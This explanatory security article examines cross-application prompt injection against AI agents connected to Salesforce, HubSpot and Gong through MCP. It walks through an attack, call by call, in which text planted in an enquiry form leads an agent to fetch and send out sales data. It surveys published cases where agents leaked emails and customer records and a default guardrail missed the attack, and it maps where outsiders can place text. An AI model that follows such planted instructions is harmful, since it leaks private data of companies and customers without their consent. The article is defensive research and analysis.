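# Cross-application prompt injection: how text in one connected system makes an AI agent act in another

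## Connected agents, access tokens and injected instructions

Cross-application prompt injection is an attack on AI agents that work across several business applications. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing the next until it finishes a task. In the attack, an outsider writes an instruction into text that the agent will read in one application, and the agent carries it out in another, using credentials the outsider does not have. This works even if neither application has a flaw, because language models do not reliably distinguish the instructions of the people they work for from instructions in the material they read.

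### The agent loop

Suppose a sales manager gives an AI agent a harmless request to "summarise this week's new leads and update their records", where a lead is a person or company that has shown interest in buying. The program that connects the model to its tools combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the manager's request into one text, called the context. The model can only produce text, so it can't open a database itself. Instead, it can write a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The first call here might name a function that searches leads, with this week's dates as its arguments. The program recognises the call, sends it to the customer database and waits for the result.

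The database returns, say, twelve records. The program adds them to the context below the manager's request and runs the model again on the whole context, which now includes the names, companies and messages of twelve strangers. The model produces the next call, which writes a summary into the first record, and the program adds the database's confirmation to the context. The same steps repeat for each remaining record. After the twelfth, the model writes an answer for the manager instead of another call, and the loop ends.

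Nothing has gone wrong in this run, but from the second step on, the context contains text written by the developer, the toolmakers, the manager and anyone who filled in a contact form that week. The model chooses each later call based on all of this text.

### Connectors, tokens and trust domains

A connector is the link through which an agent reads from or acts in one outside application. Developers used to write a new connector for every data source, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* gives this as the reason for a common standard. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is that open standard. An MCP server offers an application's tools and data, and the AI application, or host, connects to one or more servers. The messages are short. A sample call in the announcement of the latest version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contains little more than a method for calling tools,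 the tool name "search" and the argument "otters". MCP covers only the exchange of messages, so the host's developer decides how to present the returned text to the model.

To act for the manager, the agent also needs a credential. Usually this is an access token, a string of characters that lets its holder use an application's interface within set limits. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which builds on the widely used OAuth standard, lays out how the agent's software obtains one. Its first request to the server fails, and the reply contains the address where it can find the responsible authorization server. A page from that server opens in the manager's browser, the manager approves, and the authorization server issues a token, which the software then attaches to every request. (All of this is optional under the protocol, so an MCP server may do without it.)

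Each token has scopes, which are the kinds of operation it permits. Reading files might be one scope and writing them another. If the agent attempts something outside its scopes, the server refuses and names the missing scope, and the agent's software can request a new token that includes it. Under the specification, the software requests the old and new scopes together so that the agent keeps permissions it needs elsewhere. An agent's permissions can therefore grow over time without anyone deciding what the full set should be.

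An agent connected to Salesforce (customer records), HubSpot (marketing) and Gong (recorded sales calls) usually holds three tokens, one for each. The three vendors run separate trust domains, which are sets of systems whose identities and permissions are managed by one authority. MCP also forbids using one server's token on another. The client must name the server it wants a token for, and a server must reject any token issued for another server. The Agentic AI Foundation mentions that a company might let a single identity provider issue tokens for several applications, but each server would still check that every token it received was intended for it.

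Tokens do not work across domains, so a HubSpot token is useless at Salesforce. Text still crosses freely, because the agent's loop puts whatever all three systems return into one context. In the Agentic AI Foundation's account, the authorization server establishes who the caller is and what permissions it has, and the MCP server establishes whether the token is valid there and whether policy allows the call. An agent that acts on text written by a stranger will normally pass both checks, because it is the right agent, with the right token, making a kind of call it is allowed to make.

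### Instructions and data in one stream

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026). The term first meant what the paper calls direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker and types text meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, someone else places an instruction in content that the model reads during a task, and the user is the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's screening model to approve it. The applicant does not have or need access to that model. A single web page containing such an instruction can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

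The weakness arises because a model receives its context as one sequence of tokens (here meaning fragments of words, not access tokens) and computes from it what is likely to come next. Developers can mark where the manager's request and a retrieved record begin, but the marks are part of the same sequence. Training can make a model tend to give the marks weight. That tendency may be strong, but it doesn't enforce a boundary, and an attacker can search for a sentence that overcomes it.

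Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection but has no equivalent of the fix for that attack. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless web program pastes a visitor's input into the middle of a query, so a visitor who types the right punctuation can end the query early and append a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database settles the structure of the command before it fills the blank, so it treats the text only as a value, whatever characters the text contains.

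David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this cure can't be applied to current language models, since for them "there is only ever 'next token'". He says prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. Some researchers are trying to build the distinction between instructions and data into the system. Brodt and colleagues list work that encodes the two differently or gives them to different models, and they judge that these approaches require extensive redesign and sacrifice a lot of flexibility.

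Prompt injection differs from SQL injection in two other ways that matter for business agents. An injected instruction can affect anything the agent's tools and permissions reach, while the damage from SQL injection usually stays within one database. Unlike a database, which handles the same input the same way each time, a model may also ignore an injected instruction on one run and follow it on the next, so passing a single test proves little.

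### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by the engineer Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" about a program that misused its authority without any malice in its code. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on the use of the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the operators had given it a special permission, the "home files license", to write in that directory. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned its name and gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output replaced the billing records.

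Hardy found problems with each obvious fix. The compiler could refuse file names in SYSX, but some users legitimately needed to use files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files and would hold more. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when someone added a permission elsewhere. Hardy blamed the fact that the compiler had authority from both the person who ran it and its own licence, but could not specify which it was using for which file. He described a deputy in this position as "confused", and this class of problem is now called the confused deputy problem.

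| Tymshare's compiler | An agent with several connectors |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The agent |
| The user who named the output file | The outsider who wrote text that the agent reads |
| The name of the billing file | The record or address that the injected text names |
| The home files license | The access token for the second application, with its scopes |
| The operating system, which checked the licence | The second application's server, which checks the token |
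| The billing file | The second application's records |

The comparison with Tymshare's compiler is imperfect, and the differences make the agent's case worse. Tymshare's user was a customer who had started the compiler himself and lent it his own authority. The sales manager, not the outsider, starts the agent, and the outsider's text arrives in the middle of the manager's task.

Hardy's remedy does not carry over directly either. He proposed that programs use capabilities, which are references that identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, the user would supply another for the debugging output, and a file name alone would not open anything. This works because the two outputs come from different places in the compiler's code, so a programmer can attach the right authority to each. An agent's calls all come from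 the same model reading the same context, and no line of code distinguishes the calls the manager wanted from those a stranger wanted. David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do.

### From poisoned web pages to multi-step attacks

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and tested it on their own chat application. They gave a model tools for searching, fetching web addresses, reading and sending email, looking up an address book and storing notes. The tools returned only prepared content, so no real system was at risk. In one test, an instruction in an incoming email made the model read the address book and pass the instruction on in new emails, as a computer worm would. They also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat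 through instructions hidden in the web page a user had open, which the chatbot often kept following for the rest of the conversation. These were worked examples and did not measure how often such attacks succeed. Instructions in code comments, aimed at the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, were much less effective in larger programs.

A few months later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that the attack worked across real products. ChatGPT by then had plugins, an early kind of connector. Rehberger noticed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT search for flights through the Expedia plugin without the user asking. He then looked for a more powerful plugin. *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a chain in which ChatGPT read a web page through one plugin, followed the instructions on it, fetched the user's latest email through Zapier,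 a service that links applications, and sent a summary of the email to the attacker through a web request. Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working proof of concept he had seen for stealing private data through ChatGPT plugins.

Zapier responded by requiring an authenticated confirmation from the user. Rehberger thought authentication was essential because an attacker could have made ChatGPT click an ordinary confirmation link in the chat. For Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth and so probably acted on a user's behalf. He sampled a few and found more that were vulnerable to the same attack, including one that let a web page create repositories in a user's GitHub account. He did not claim to have measured how common the weakness was.

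Attacks have since come to involve more steps. Brodt and colleagues divide them into seven stages, from the first injection through persistence and remote control to the final damage, and propose the word "promptware" for instructions that behave like malware. They sorted 36 published incidents and studies by the number of stages each involved. The three from 2023 had two or three stages. Seven of the twelve from 2024 had four or more, as did fifteen of the twenty-one from 2025 and January 2026. None of the 36 had more than five. The attack spread to another agent, user or application in none of the 2023 cases, three of the 2024 cases and eight of the later ones. In one of those eight, from August 2025, an issue posted on GitHub led Perplexity's Comet browser to take data from Gmail.

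The direction of the trend is believable, because products gained tools and permissions over the same years. The exact numbers are less reliable. The 36 cases are prominent ones, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so they mainly show what is possible and are weak evidence of what criminals commonly do. The 2023 group also omits Rehberger's plugin attack, which moved from one plugin to another, so its figure of zero is arguably too low.

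### What counts as cross-application

Cross-application prompt injection is indirect prompt injection in which text that an agent reads in one application causes it to act in another. The action does not have to change any data. In Rehberger's demonstration, the decisive step was reading a mailbox.

Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, which gets a model to do what its training or its developer's instructions would have it refuse, such as explaining how to commit a crime. An attacker may need a jailbreak as well, but Brodt and colleagues point out that injection alone may suffice if the model would ordinarily perform the requested action. For example, a sales agent is meant to update customer records, so it may still do so at a stranger's request even if its model refuses every dangerous question.

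In a prompt injection attack, the access token stays with the agent, which uses it to carry out the injected instructions. An attacker who steals a token, as in the 2025 Salesloft Drift case, can send requests from their own machine without involving a model. The Model Context Protocol (2026) security guidance lists token theft as a separate threat and prescribes secure storage. Secure storage does not prevent injection, because the agent can still use the token.

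Many injections stay within one application, for instance when an email causes an assistant to forward other emails from the same mailbox. Cross-application injections involve the same failure in the model, but they are harder to notice from one application's logs. A mail administrator has both the incoming and outgoing messages in the same logs. When the injected text is in a marketing system and the agent acts in the customer database, each application records only its own part of the attack, and only the software that runs the agent handles both.

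## How an instruction in one application becomes an action in another

Companies connect agents to several systems on purpose. When Salesforce (2026) released its hosted MCP servers to all customers in April, it described a financial services company whose assistant compares won deals in Salesforce with entries in the company's accounts. HubSpot (2026) opened its own server to all customers the same month.

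Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, imagines what an attacker could do with an agent of this kind. Kundan Kolhe leads product strategy for agent security at Okta, which sells identity software, and he wrote the article for the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. His hypothetical agent works across Salesforce, HubSpot and Gong, with a separate token for each. Someone plants an instruction in HubSpot that tells the agent to forward Salesforce opportunities to an external address. (An opportunity is Salesforce's record of a possible sale, usually with the customer's name, the amount and the expected closing date.)

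The example is only a few sentences long, and Kolhe does not claim to have tested it. He does not say what the user had asked the agent to do, where in HubSpot the text was, or which tool sent the data. The vendors' documentation makes it possible to fill in most of these details.

### The attack, call by call

Suppose the sales manager asks the agent for short notes on the companies that got in touch this week. Their enquiries are in HubSpot, and Gong may have recorded earlier calls with them. The task does not require Salesforce, but the agent has a Salesforce token because the manager approved that connection months ago. The token lasts a year by default (Salesforce, 2026).

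The agent first calls HubSpot with the HubSpot token. HubSpot checks that the manager gave the connector permission to read contacts and that the manager may see these particular records. Both are true, so HubSpot returns the week's enquiries, including one written by an outsider. The context now contains the outsider's instruction as well as the manager's request. HubSpot's guide to the connector does not cover logging, but even a complete log would show only that the manager's connection had read some contacts, which is what the manager wanted.

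Next, the agent uses the Gong token to request a brief on each company from Gong. What Gong checks depends on how the company set up the connection. With personal access, the agent reaches only what the manager may already see in Gong. With shared access, everyone who uses the integration shares a single token and sees the same data. Gong returns its summaries, which join the enquiries in the context. Gong doesn't describe a log of agent calls in its guide either.

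To finish the manager's task, the model only has to write the notes. Instead, it follows the injected text and produces a call that searches Salesforce for open opportunities, and the agent's software attaches the Salesforce token. Salesforce checks that the token includes the scope for MCP servers and that an administrator has switched on the server. The company can also limit access to chosen users and network addresses. The tool then runs with the manager's own permissions, down to individual records and fields. Sales managers look at opportunities every day, so the query passes and the opportunities enter the model's context.

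Salesforce also lets administrators label tools so that an agent asks for confirmation before a destructive operation. The label would not help here, because reading a record is not destructive and the agent's software may ignore the label.

According to Salesforce's *Security Best Practices*, its log records which operations an agent performed, on which kinds of data and when, under the name of the user who authorised the connection. The log also marks MCP traffic, so an investigator could tell that an agent read the opportunities rather than the manager, but it does not record why. Salesforce advises administrators to look for errors and for unexpected users or network addresses, but the injected query succeeds, runs under the manager's name and comes from the agent's usual network address.

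Salesforce bases these checks on who signed in. *SObject All MCP Server*, the reference page for Salesforce's most capable record server, describes giving an agent its user's full permissions and "trusting them to prompt appropriately". The manager in this example did prompt appropriately, but Salesforce cannot detect that someone else supplied the instruction, because its server receives only the tool's name and the arguments.

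One more call sends the opportunities out. The server handling that call again finds a valid token and a permitted user, so every check in the sequence passes. Kolhe attributes this to the lack of any shared proof of what an agent may do across systems, and proposes credentials that would carry that proof.

### Which application could send the data out

Kolhe does not name the tool used for the last call. As of November 2026, HubSpot's connector includes a tool that could send data out, and Gong's does not. Whether Salesforce's does depends on what an administrator has added.

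According to HubSpot, an agent connected to it can create and publish landing pages, website pages and blog posts, and can schedule social media posts if the user has granted a scope for that. A published page would expose the opportunities to anyone who knew where to find it, but colleagues and customers could also find it, so the leak would be conspicuous. The user also needs permission to publish, which a sales manager may not have. The agent can only draft marketing emails, so someone else would have to send them.

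HubSpot's connector can also change over time. Its scopes depend on which tools exist when a user installs it and which permissions the user grants, and nobody chooses them one by one. When HubSpot adds tools that need new scopes, existing users have to reinstall the connector to grant them. Two colleagues with the same role can therefore have agents with different access, depending on when each last installed the connector.

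Salesforce's most capable record server lets an agent query, search, create, update and delete records, but has no tool for sending messages. Salesforce's *Products Supporting MCP* lists three narrower versions, which allow only reading, only creating and updating, or only deleting. The read-only version would protect a company's records from changes but would not prevent this theft, which uses Salesforce only for reading.

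Administrators can also build their own servers, as Salesforce's *Custom MCP Servers* explains, and these may provide a way to send data out of the company. A custom server can offer the company's own code and automations as tools, including automations that contact external systems. For sales staff, Salesforce suggests tools such as one that adds information to a lead from an outside data source. That tool sends a request out of the company, but it helps an attacker only if the attacker can choose the destination or read what arrives there. An automation that emails any text it is given to any address it is given would let an attacker do both. Salesforce's *Standard MCP Servers Reference* also lists a much broader server, Headless 360, which is in beta and gives access to Salesforce's setup functions. Like all the standard servers, it is off until an administrator enables it.

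Gong documents three read-only tools. Two answer questions about an account or a deal, and the third produces a brief. They return AI-generated summaries instead of transcripts or messages. Other descriptions of the connector differ slightly. Gong's *About This MCP Connection*, a listing for users of Anthropic's Claude, mentions adding meetings that Gong did not record, which sounds like a write operation. tl;dv, another vendor, reported that Anthropic's connector directory listed a tool for fetching transcripts in October 2026, but could not test which description was current. Neither function would deliver anything to an outsider. But a transcript tool would put a caller's exact words into the context, whereas a summary might drop or reword an instruction. Gong (2026) has also announced that its own agents can draw on data from external systems, so text from another application could influence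 a summary before the manager's agent receives it.

| Application | Text that outsiders can write | Private data | Possible exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HubSpot | Enquiries, emails, chat messages | Customer records and correspondence | Public web pages, blog posts, social media posts |
| Salesforce | Records that contain outsiders' text, such as leads | Opportunities, accounts, contacts | None on the standard record server; custom tools that contact external systems |
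| Gong | Calls and emails with customers, normally summarised | Analysis of those calls and emails | None documented |

With HubSpot's documented tools, the agent could publish the opportunities but not email them privately. The private forwarding that Kolhe describes would therefore need a suitable custom tool in Salesforce or something outside the three applications, such as a connected email account.

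### Three stages and three capabilities

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of theft into three stages. In "parasitic ingestion", the agent reads the outsider's text through an ordinary tool. In "privacy collection", the text leads the agent to fetch private data with another tool. In "privacy disclosure", the agent sends the data to a place the attacker controls. In the running example, these stages are the HubSpot query, the Salesforce query and the final call.

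In their own example, a user asks for recent social media posts about a conference, and one of the posts contains an instruction. The agent follows it, reads a settings file that holds access keys, emails the file to the attacker and then shows the user the posts. Earlier research on MCP had mostly looked at malicious servers, which a victim first has to install. In this attack all the servers are legitimate, and the attacker doesn't need to know in advance how the victim has set up the agent. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) includes such chains of individually harmless tools among its 38 categories of threat to MCP systems.

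Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Each of these makes one of the stages possible. An administrator can check for all three before an attack by reviewing the list of connectors, whereas the stages become visible only during one.

Willison writes that researchers have reported attacks of this kind on many products, and that the vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. That works when one company controls the whole product. With MCP, users combine tools from different sources, and no vendor can fix the combination. HubSpot, for example, doesn't know that an agent reading its contacts also holds a Salesforce token. Willison concludes that people who mix tools can stay safe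 only by avoiding the trifecta entirely.

That advice is hard for a sales team to follow, because an agent that reads enquiries, looks up customers and writes back to them needs all three capabilities for its ordinary work. Avoiding the trifecta also does not prevent every kind of harm. An agent that cannot send data out could still overwrite Salesforce records by following instructions in a stranger's text.

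### Counting the routes

The number of ways data could leave grows quickly as a company adds applications. Let R be the number of connected applications that return text an outsider can write, P the number that hold private data, and X the number that offer an exit. A route consists of one application for each role, and the same application may fill more than one. The number of routes is therefore

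R × P × X.

All three applications in the example hold private data and return some form of text from outsiders. If Salesforce has a custom tool that can reach an outsider, both it and HubSpot are exits, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 routes. Only HubSpot and Salesforce can fill all three roles, so two routes stay inside one application and the other 16 cross between applications. In one of those 16, the agent reads an instruction in HubSpot, collects opportunities from Salesforce and publishes them through HubSpot.

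With only Salesforce's standard record server, X falls to 1, which leaves nine routes, eight of them crossing applications. Connecting an email account increases the number of routes because the account has all three properties: strangers can write to it, it holds private messages and it can send. Adding it to the original 18-route setup raises the total to 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 routes, of which three stay inside one application and 45 cross applications. An administrator who approves the email connector is judging one application, but the approval adds 30 routes, and 29 of those involve at least one of the others.

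This counts possible routes and does not measure risk. It gives a route through a Gong summary the same weight as one through an enquiry that the agent reads word for word, and a public blog post the same weight as a private email. It leaves out how sensitive the data is, how likely the model is to follow the injected instruction and whether a person would step in. The count is more useful for comparing configurations. For example, removing the only exit reduces the number of routes to zero, however many applications the agent reads.

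### A census of MCP tools

To measure how common suitable tools are, Zhao and colleagues collected 1,360 MCP servers, which offered 12,230 tools, from two public directories and an open-source list. They judged 1,062 of the tools (8.7%) exploitable, and 370 of the servers (27.2%) had at least one such tool.

The researchers counted a tool as exploitable if it could fetch text that an attacker might control, read private data, or send arbitrary text to an external destination. They gave a language model the descriptions and input formats of all the tools on a server and asked it which of these things each tool could do. Three reviewers then checked each result and settled disagreements by majority vote. This left 5,666 candidates.

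The researchers then tested each candidate by having an agent in Cursor, a programming application, call it by name. Where they could, they planted marked text or fake secrets to see whether the tool retrieved or sent them. A language model examined the records of these runs, and the three reviewers checked its conclusions. The final figure includes only the 1,062 tools that passed this test. Of these, 487 could fetch outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Some could do more than one of these, and two could do all three.

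The running test is the strongest part of the method because it does not rely on what a tool's author wrote about it. When the reviewers judged a tool's capabilities, they saw the model's summary, reasoning and answer, which may have made them more likely to agree with the model. The researchers then used the reviewers' labels to measure the model's accuracy, so its reported 85.5% precision in the first step may be too high.

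A tool can be correctly labeled "exploitable" for doing its normal job, such as fetching a web page or sending an email. Most of the servers counted in the 27.2% figure offer only one of the three capabilities, and just two offer all three, so the figure does not mean that an attacker could steal data through more than a quarter of servers. The census also does not show which servers people connect to the same agent, or whether a model would follow an injected instruction to use them. In the running test, the researchers' own prompts told the agent which tool to call.

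For business applications, by contrast, the census probably undercounts. It included only servers that a user can download and run with a single command, so it left out vendor-hosted services such as the Salesforce, HubSpot and Gong connectors. About 30% of the servers in the sample also required tokens that the researchers could not easily get, for example because the provider required a credit card or a company account. Tools they could not run had little chance of passing the test, and tools that read customer records are more likely than most to require such tokens.

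Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the tools would work together in an attack. They chose popular tools for each capability and built ten chains, nine by random pairing across servers and one within a single server. In each trial, a simulated user asked the agent to open content that contained an injected instruction. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten trials, and data leaked in 36 of the 100 trials overall.

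Success rates varied widely between chains. One that led from a web page to a local file to Gmail succeeded eight times out of ten. Another, which required the model to copy a work plan into the name of a folder in a music collection, never worked. The researchers suspect that the model was reluctant to combine such unrelated tools. One failed chain is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, attacks on sales software would be more likely to succeed, because HubSpot, Salesforce and Gong all deal with the same customers and moving from one to another looks like ordinary work.

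Leak rates also varied widely by model. In a further test with the web page, local file and Gmail chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 trials each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75. The researchers used the same three styles of injected prompt for every model, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would resist an attacker who keeps revising the text. They also let the agents run tools without asking for approval, as some users do. They cite published usage figures in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users approved everything automatically.

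### A tested version in OpenAI's Agent Builder

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* describes a test close to Kolhe's hypothetical. PromptArmor, which monitors the security of other companies' AI products, ran the test about a week after OpenAI released Agent Builder, a tool that lets people without programming skills assemble workflows from several agents. The injected text came in through a Google Form instead of HubSpot, and the data left through Gmail.

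PromptArmor built a sales workflow with three agents that ran in sequence. One collected responses from a web form for potential customers. Another retrieved the past week's new leads and contacts from Salesforce. The last received everything the others had gathered. It could also send emails and create Salesforce contacts. All three reached the applications through MCP tools from Zapier.

PromptArmor, posing as an attacker, filled in the form as a partner with a confidentiality agreement who was finalising a deal, and asked for customer data. The last agent emailed the Salesforce records to the address PromptArmor had given.

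Dividing the work among three agents did not prevent the theft. The agent that read the form could not send email, so it lacked the trifecta on its own, but its output went to an agent that could send email. The attack was also simpler than Kolhe's in one respect, because the workflow queried Salesforce on every run and the outsider did not have to make any agent do so. The injected text only had to change the content and recipient of an email that the last agent was already meant to write.

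In its displayed reasoning, the agent that read the form called the text a social engineering attempt and said it did not intend to act on it. It then concluded that it could pass the text along as long as it did not carry out the request itself, and it did so word for word. This was reasonable in isolation, since its job was to report what the form contained. But the agent that could send email received the same text and followed it. A model that resists injection when tested by itself may therefore still pass an attack on to a model that doesn't.

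According to PromptArmor, OpenAI acknowledges that workflows built with the tool remain open to prompt injection even when users adopt its protections. It recommends these:

- having a person approve actions
- using structured outputs, which restrict what a step can produce to a set format
- using recent models
- keeping untrusted text out of the developer's standing instructions
- adding Guardrails, a step that checks data before it moves on.

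PromptArmor repeated the attack with a Guardrails step added before the last agent. The step was set to detect jailbreaks using the default model, GPT-4.1-mini, and the default confidence threshold of 70%, but it let the form entry through. PromptArmor points out that the guardrail is also a language model, so an attacker can mislead it in the same way as the agents. PromptArmor doesn't report how many attempts it made or how many worked, so the test shows that the attack is possible and that the default guardrail can miss it, but not how often either happens.

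PromptArmor did not report trying structured outputs, which limit what one agent can pass to another. If the first agent could pass on only a name, a company and an email address, an instruction would be much less likely to reach the next agent, although a free-text field for the customer's message could still carry one. PromptArmor also left out human approval, which would have given someone the chance to notice that the email was sending customer records to a stranger. It said it left this step out because it had seen enterprise teams build similar workflows without it, and because people create these workflows so that they no longer have to be involved.

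## Where outsiders can place text that the agent will read

An outsider who wants to steer the sales manager's agent first has to place text where the agent will find it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents and database records among the possible entry points. Anyone can fill in a contact form, but editing a shared document requires an account or an invitation, and a malicious application can contribute text only after the victim connects it.

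### Entry points open to anyone

In the running example, the easiest way in is an enquiry form that feeds HubSpot. Anyone who finds the company's website can fill it in, and the agent reads the message when somebody asks about new leads. Salesforce can also collect leads through a web form, and ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's own agents, used one as its entry point. A manager who asks for a summary of the week's leads usually wants to avoid reading them all, so the agent may well be the first to read the message, although in a small company someone may read every enquiry as it arrives.

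Anyone who has an email address can be sent text by an outsider. HubSpot stores the correspondence with each contact, and the agent reads it when it looks up the contact's history. By then the recipient has probably opened the email. Google (2025) also lists calendar invitations as a place where instructions can be hidden. People tend to look at an invitation's title and time, whereas an agent preparing for the meeting would also read the description. Support tickets, which Salesforce stores as cases, normally go to a member of staff first, unless the company has an agent sort them.

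Recorded calls are a less obvious entry point. Gong records whatever a prospect says on a call, and the agent may later query Gong about the account. An odd instruction would be hard to slip past the salesperson on the call, and Gong's summary might leave it out. The idea that spoken words could steer the agent is an inference from how the connector works. Gong also draws on emails with customers, where an outsider has more control over the exact wording.

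A person who reads the text first may still miss the instruction. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found that about 70% of the injected instructions they collected from websites were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as metadata and comments in the code. Emails can hide text in similar ways. A second agent isn't a reliable reader either, since it may pass the injection on, as in PromptArmor's workflow. If a company sets its agent to start work whenever a form or email arrives, nobody has time to check the text first. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an attack may succeed without any direct input from the user.

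### Entry points that need an account or a shared document

Other text comes from people to whom a company or platform has given access, such as partners with a login, members of a customer forum and collaborators on a document. Administrators can block these people's accounts, but requiring an account is not always much of an obstacle because many forums let anyone register for free.

People tend to check a shared document only once. A manager might read a partner's price list, connect the folder to the agent and never open the list again. The partner can still edit the list, and the agent reads whichever version is current.

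In Salesforce, only people with an account can edit most records directly, but those records can still contain text written by outsiders. A salesperson who pastes a prospect's email into the notes on an opportunity stores an outsider's text under an employee's name, and so does an agent that copies a HubSpot enquiry into Salesforce. An administrator who trusts a field because only staff can edit it is therefore also trusting some outsiders.

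| Entry point | Who can write there | When the agent reads it | Does a person see it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HubSpot enquiries and chat messages | Anyone | When it looks up contacts | Not reliably |
| HubSpot emails | Anyone with an address to write to | When it reads a contact's history | Usually, apart from hidden text |
| Salesforce leads from web forms | Anyone | When it searches leads | Not reliably |
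| Salesforce notes and opportunities | Account holders, who may paste in outsiders' words | When it searches those records | Usually the person who pasted the text |
| Gong calls (inferred) | Anyone who joins a call | When it asks Gong about the account | The salesperson hears it |
| Shared documents | Anyone with permission to edit | When it searches or opens them | Perhaps only an earlier version |
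| A connected app or tool | Its developer | Descriptions before any call, results after each call | Rarely |

### One connected app misdirecting another

If the victim connects a malicious application, its developer does not have to wait for the agent to come across a particular record. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) studies this problem in ChatGPT's app store, where apps from different developers share one context with the user and with each other. The store grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 in early May 2026, with 369 added in March. These figures count available apps, including 32 of OpenAI's own, and do not measure how many people have connected several apps at once.

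An official feature lets an app send the model a message, such as a request to summarize the app's results, and 75 of the 888 apps used it. The message stays in the shared context, where it can influence what the model does with other apps.

To test this, Wang and colleagues built a malicious app that finds tourist attractions and a harmless one that searches for hotels. In their main scenario, the user asks for viewpoints near Tokyo. The attractions app returns a genuine list but adds a false statement that the user is going to Osaka. When the user later asks for hotels, ChatGPT has the hotel app search in Osaka. The user will probably blame the hotel app or ChatGPT for the mistake, even though the hotel app worked properly. In a more aggressive version, the added text makes ChatGPT call the hotel app immediately, before the user has asked for a hotel.

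Both versions worked on all six models the researchers tried: o3, GPT-5.2 (two variants), GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. One GPT-5.2 variant needed a reworded message because it received the app's text as if the user had written it. The researchers ran several chats per model but don't report how often the attacks succeeded, so their results can't show whether GPT-5.5 was harder to mislead than o3.

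Wang and colleagues never published their apps, so they did not test whether OpenAI's review would stop a malicious one. They doubt that it would, because some apps compose their messages at runtime from text on the developer's server, which a reviewer would not see in the submitted code.

In another experiment, which is more relevant to the sales agent, the researchers tried other ways for an app to influence GPT-5.5. Instructions in a tool's description worked. Instructions in the structured data that a tool returned also reached the model, but it followed none of the variants they tried. A HubSpot enquiry reaches the agent as data returned by a tool, so this is weak evidence that a recent model resists text in a record better than it resists a malicious app. The experiment tested one model with an unstated number of attempts, and the researchers leave open that better wording would succeed.

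They also found undocumented settings that could hide an app's message from the user and give it the same priority as the platform's own instructions. None of the outside developers' code they examined used these settings. The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI in March 2026, but OpenAI ruled it outside its bug bounty programme, which treats prompt injection as a model behaviour issue. The settings still worked in May. Wang and colleagues argue that OpenAI could easily remove them, but that this would not solve the underlying problem, because ChatGPT relies on the shared context to combine apps.

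### Tools that offer to help

A malicious tool can do harm without sending the model a message of this kind. The model chooses which tools to call partly from their descriptions, which users seldom see. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and Cui, 2025) examined tools described as helpers for legitimate ones. One legitimate tool finds financial news but needs a company's stock ticker instead of its name. The researchers added a tool described as converting names into tickers. GPT-4o called it even though the model could supply the tickers without it.

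Once the agent calls such a helper, the helper's developer can collect data by making it request more than it needs. A tool described as an address checker might also request the user's current location. The developer can also corrupt data that other tools use. In one run, the researchers' helper replaced Netflix's ticker with Nike's, so an agent trading shares could have acted on the wrong company's price.

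Li and colleagues then wrote a program that generated malicious helpers for each of 66 tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular frameworks for building agents. The program gave an agent running on GPT-4o tasks that required the legitimate tool, and recorded whether the agent also ran a helper just before or just after it. The agent did so at least once in five runs for 50 of the 66 tools. The helpers obtained data from 48 of the tools and corrupted the inputs or results of 45.

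One success in five is a low bar, but many of the attacks were much more reliable. In each framework, when the helper went before its target, the attack succeeded in all five runs on at least half of the tools that the researchers managed to hijack.

The sample is less solid, because the researchers tested only those of 281 tools that they could set up without a paid account or a complicated environment, which probably left out many business applications. They also ran the main test only on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They believe that models with stronger reasoning are more exposed, because such models are better at inferring how the helper relates to its target, but the 66-tool test cannot confirm this. The 75% is the share of legitimate tools that a malicious tool could exploit once installed, not an estimate of how many malicious tools are in circulation.

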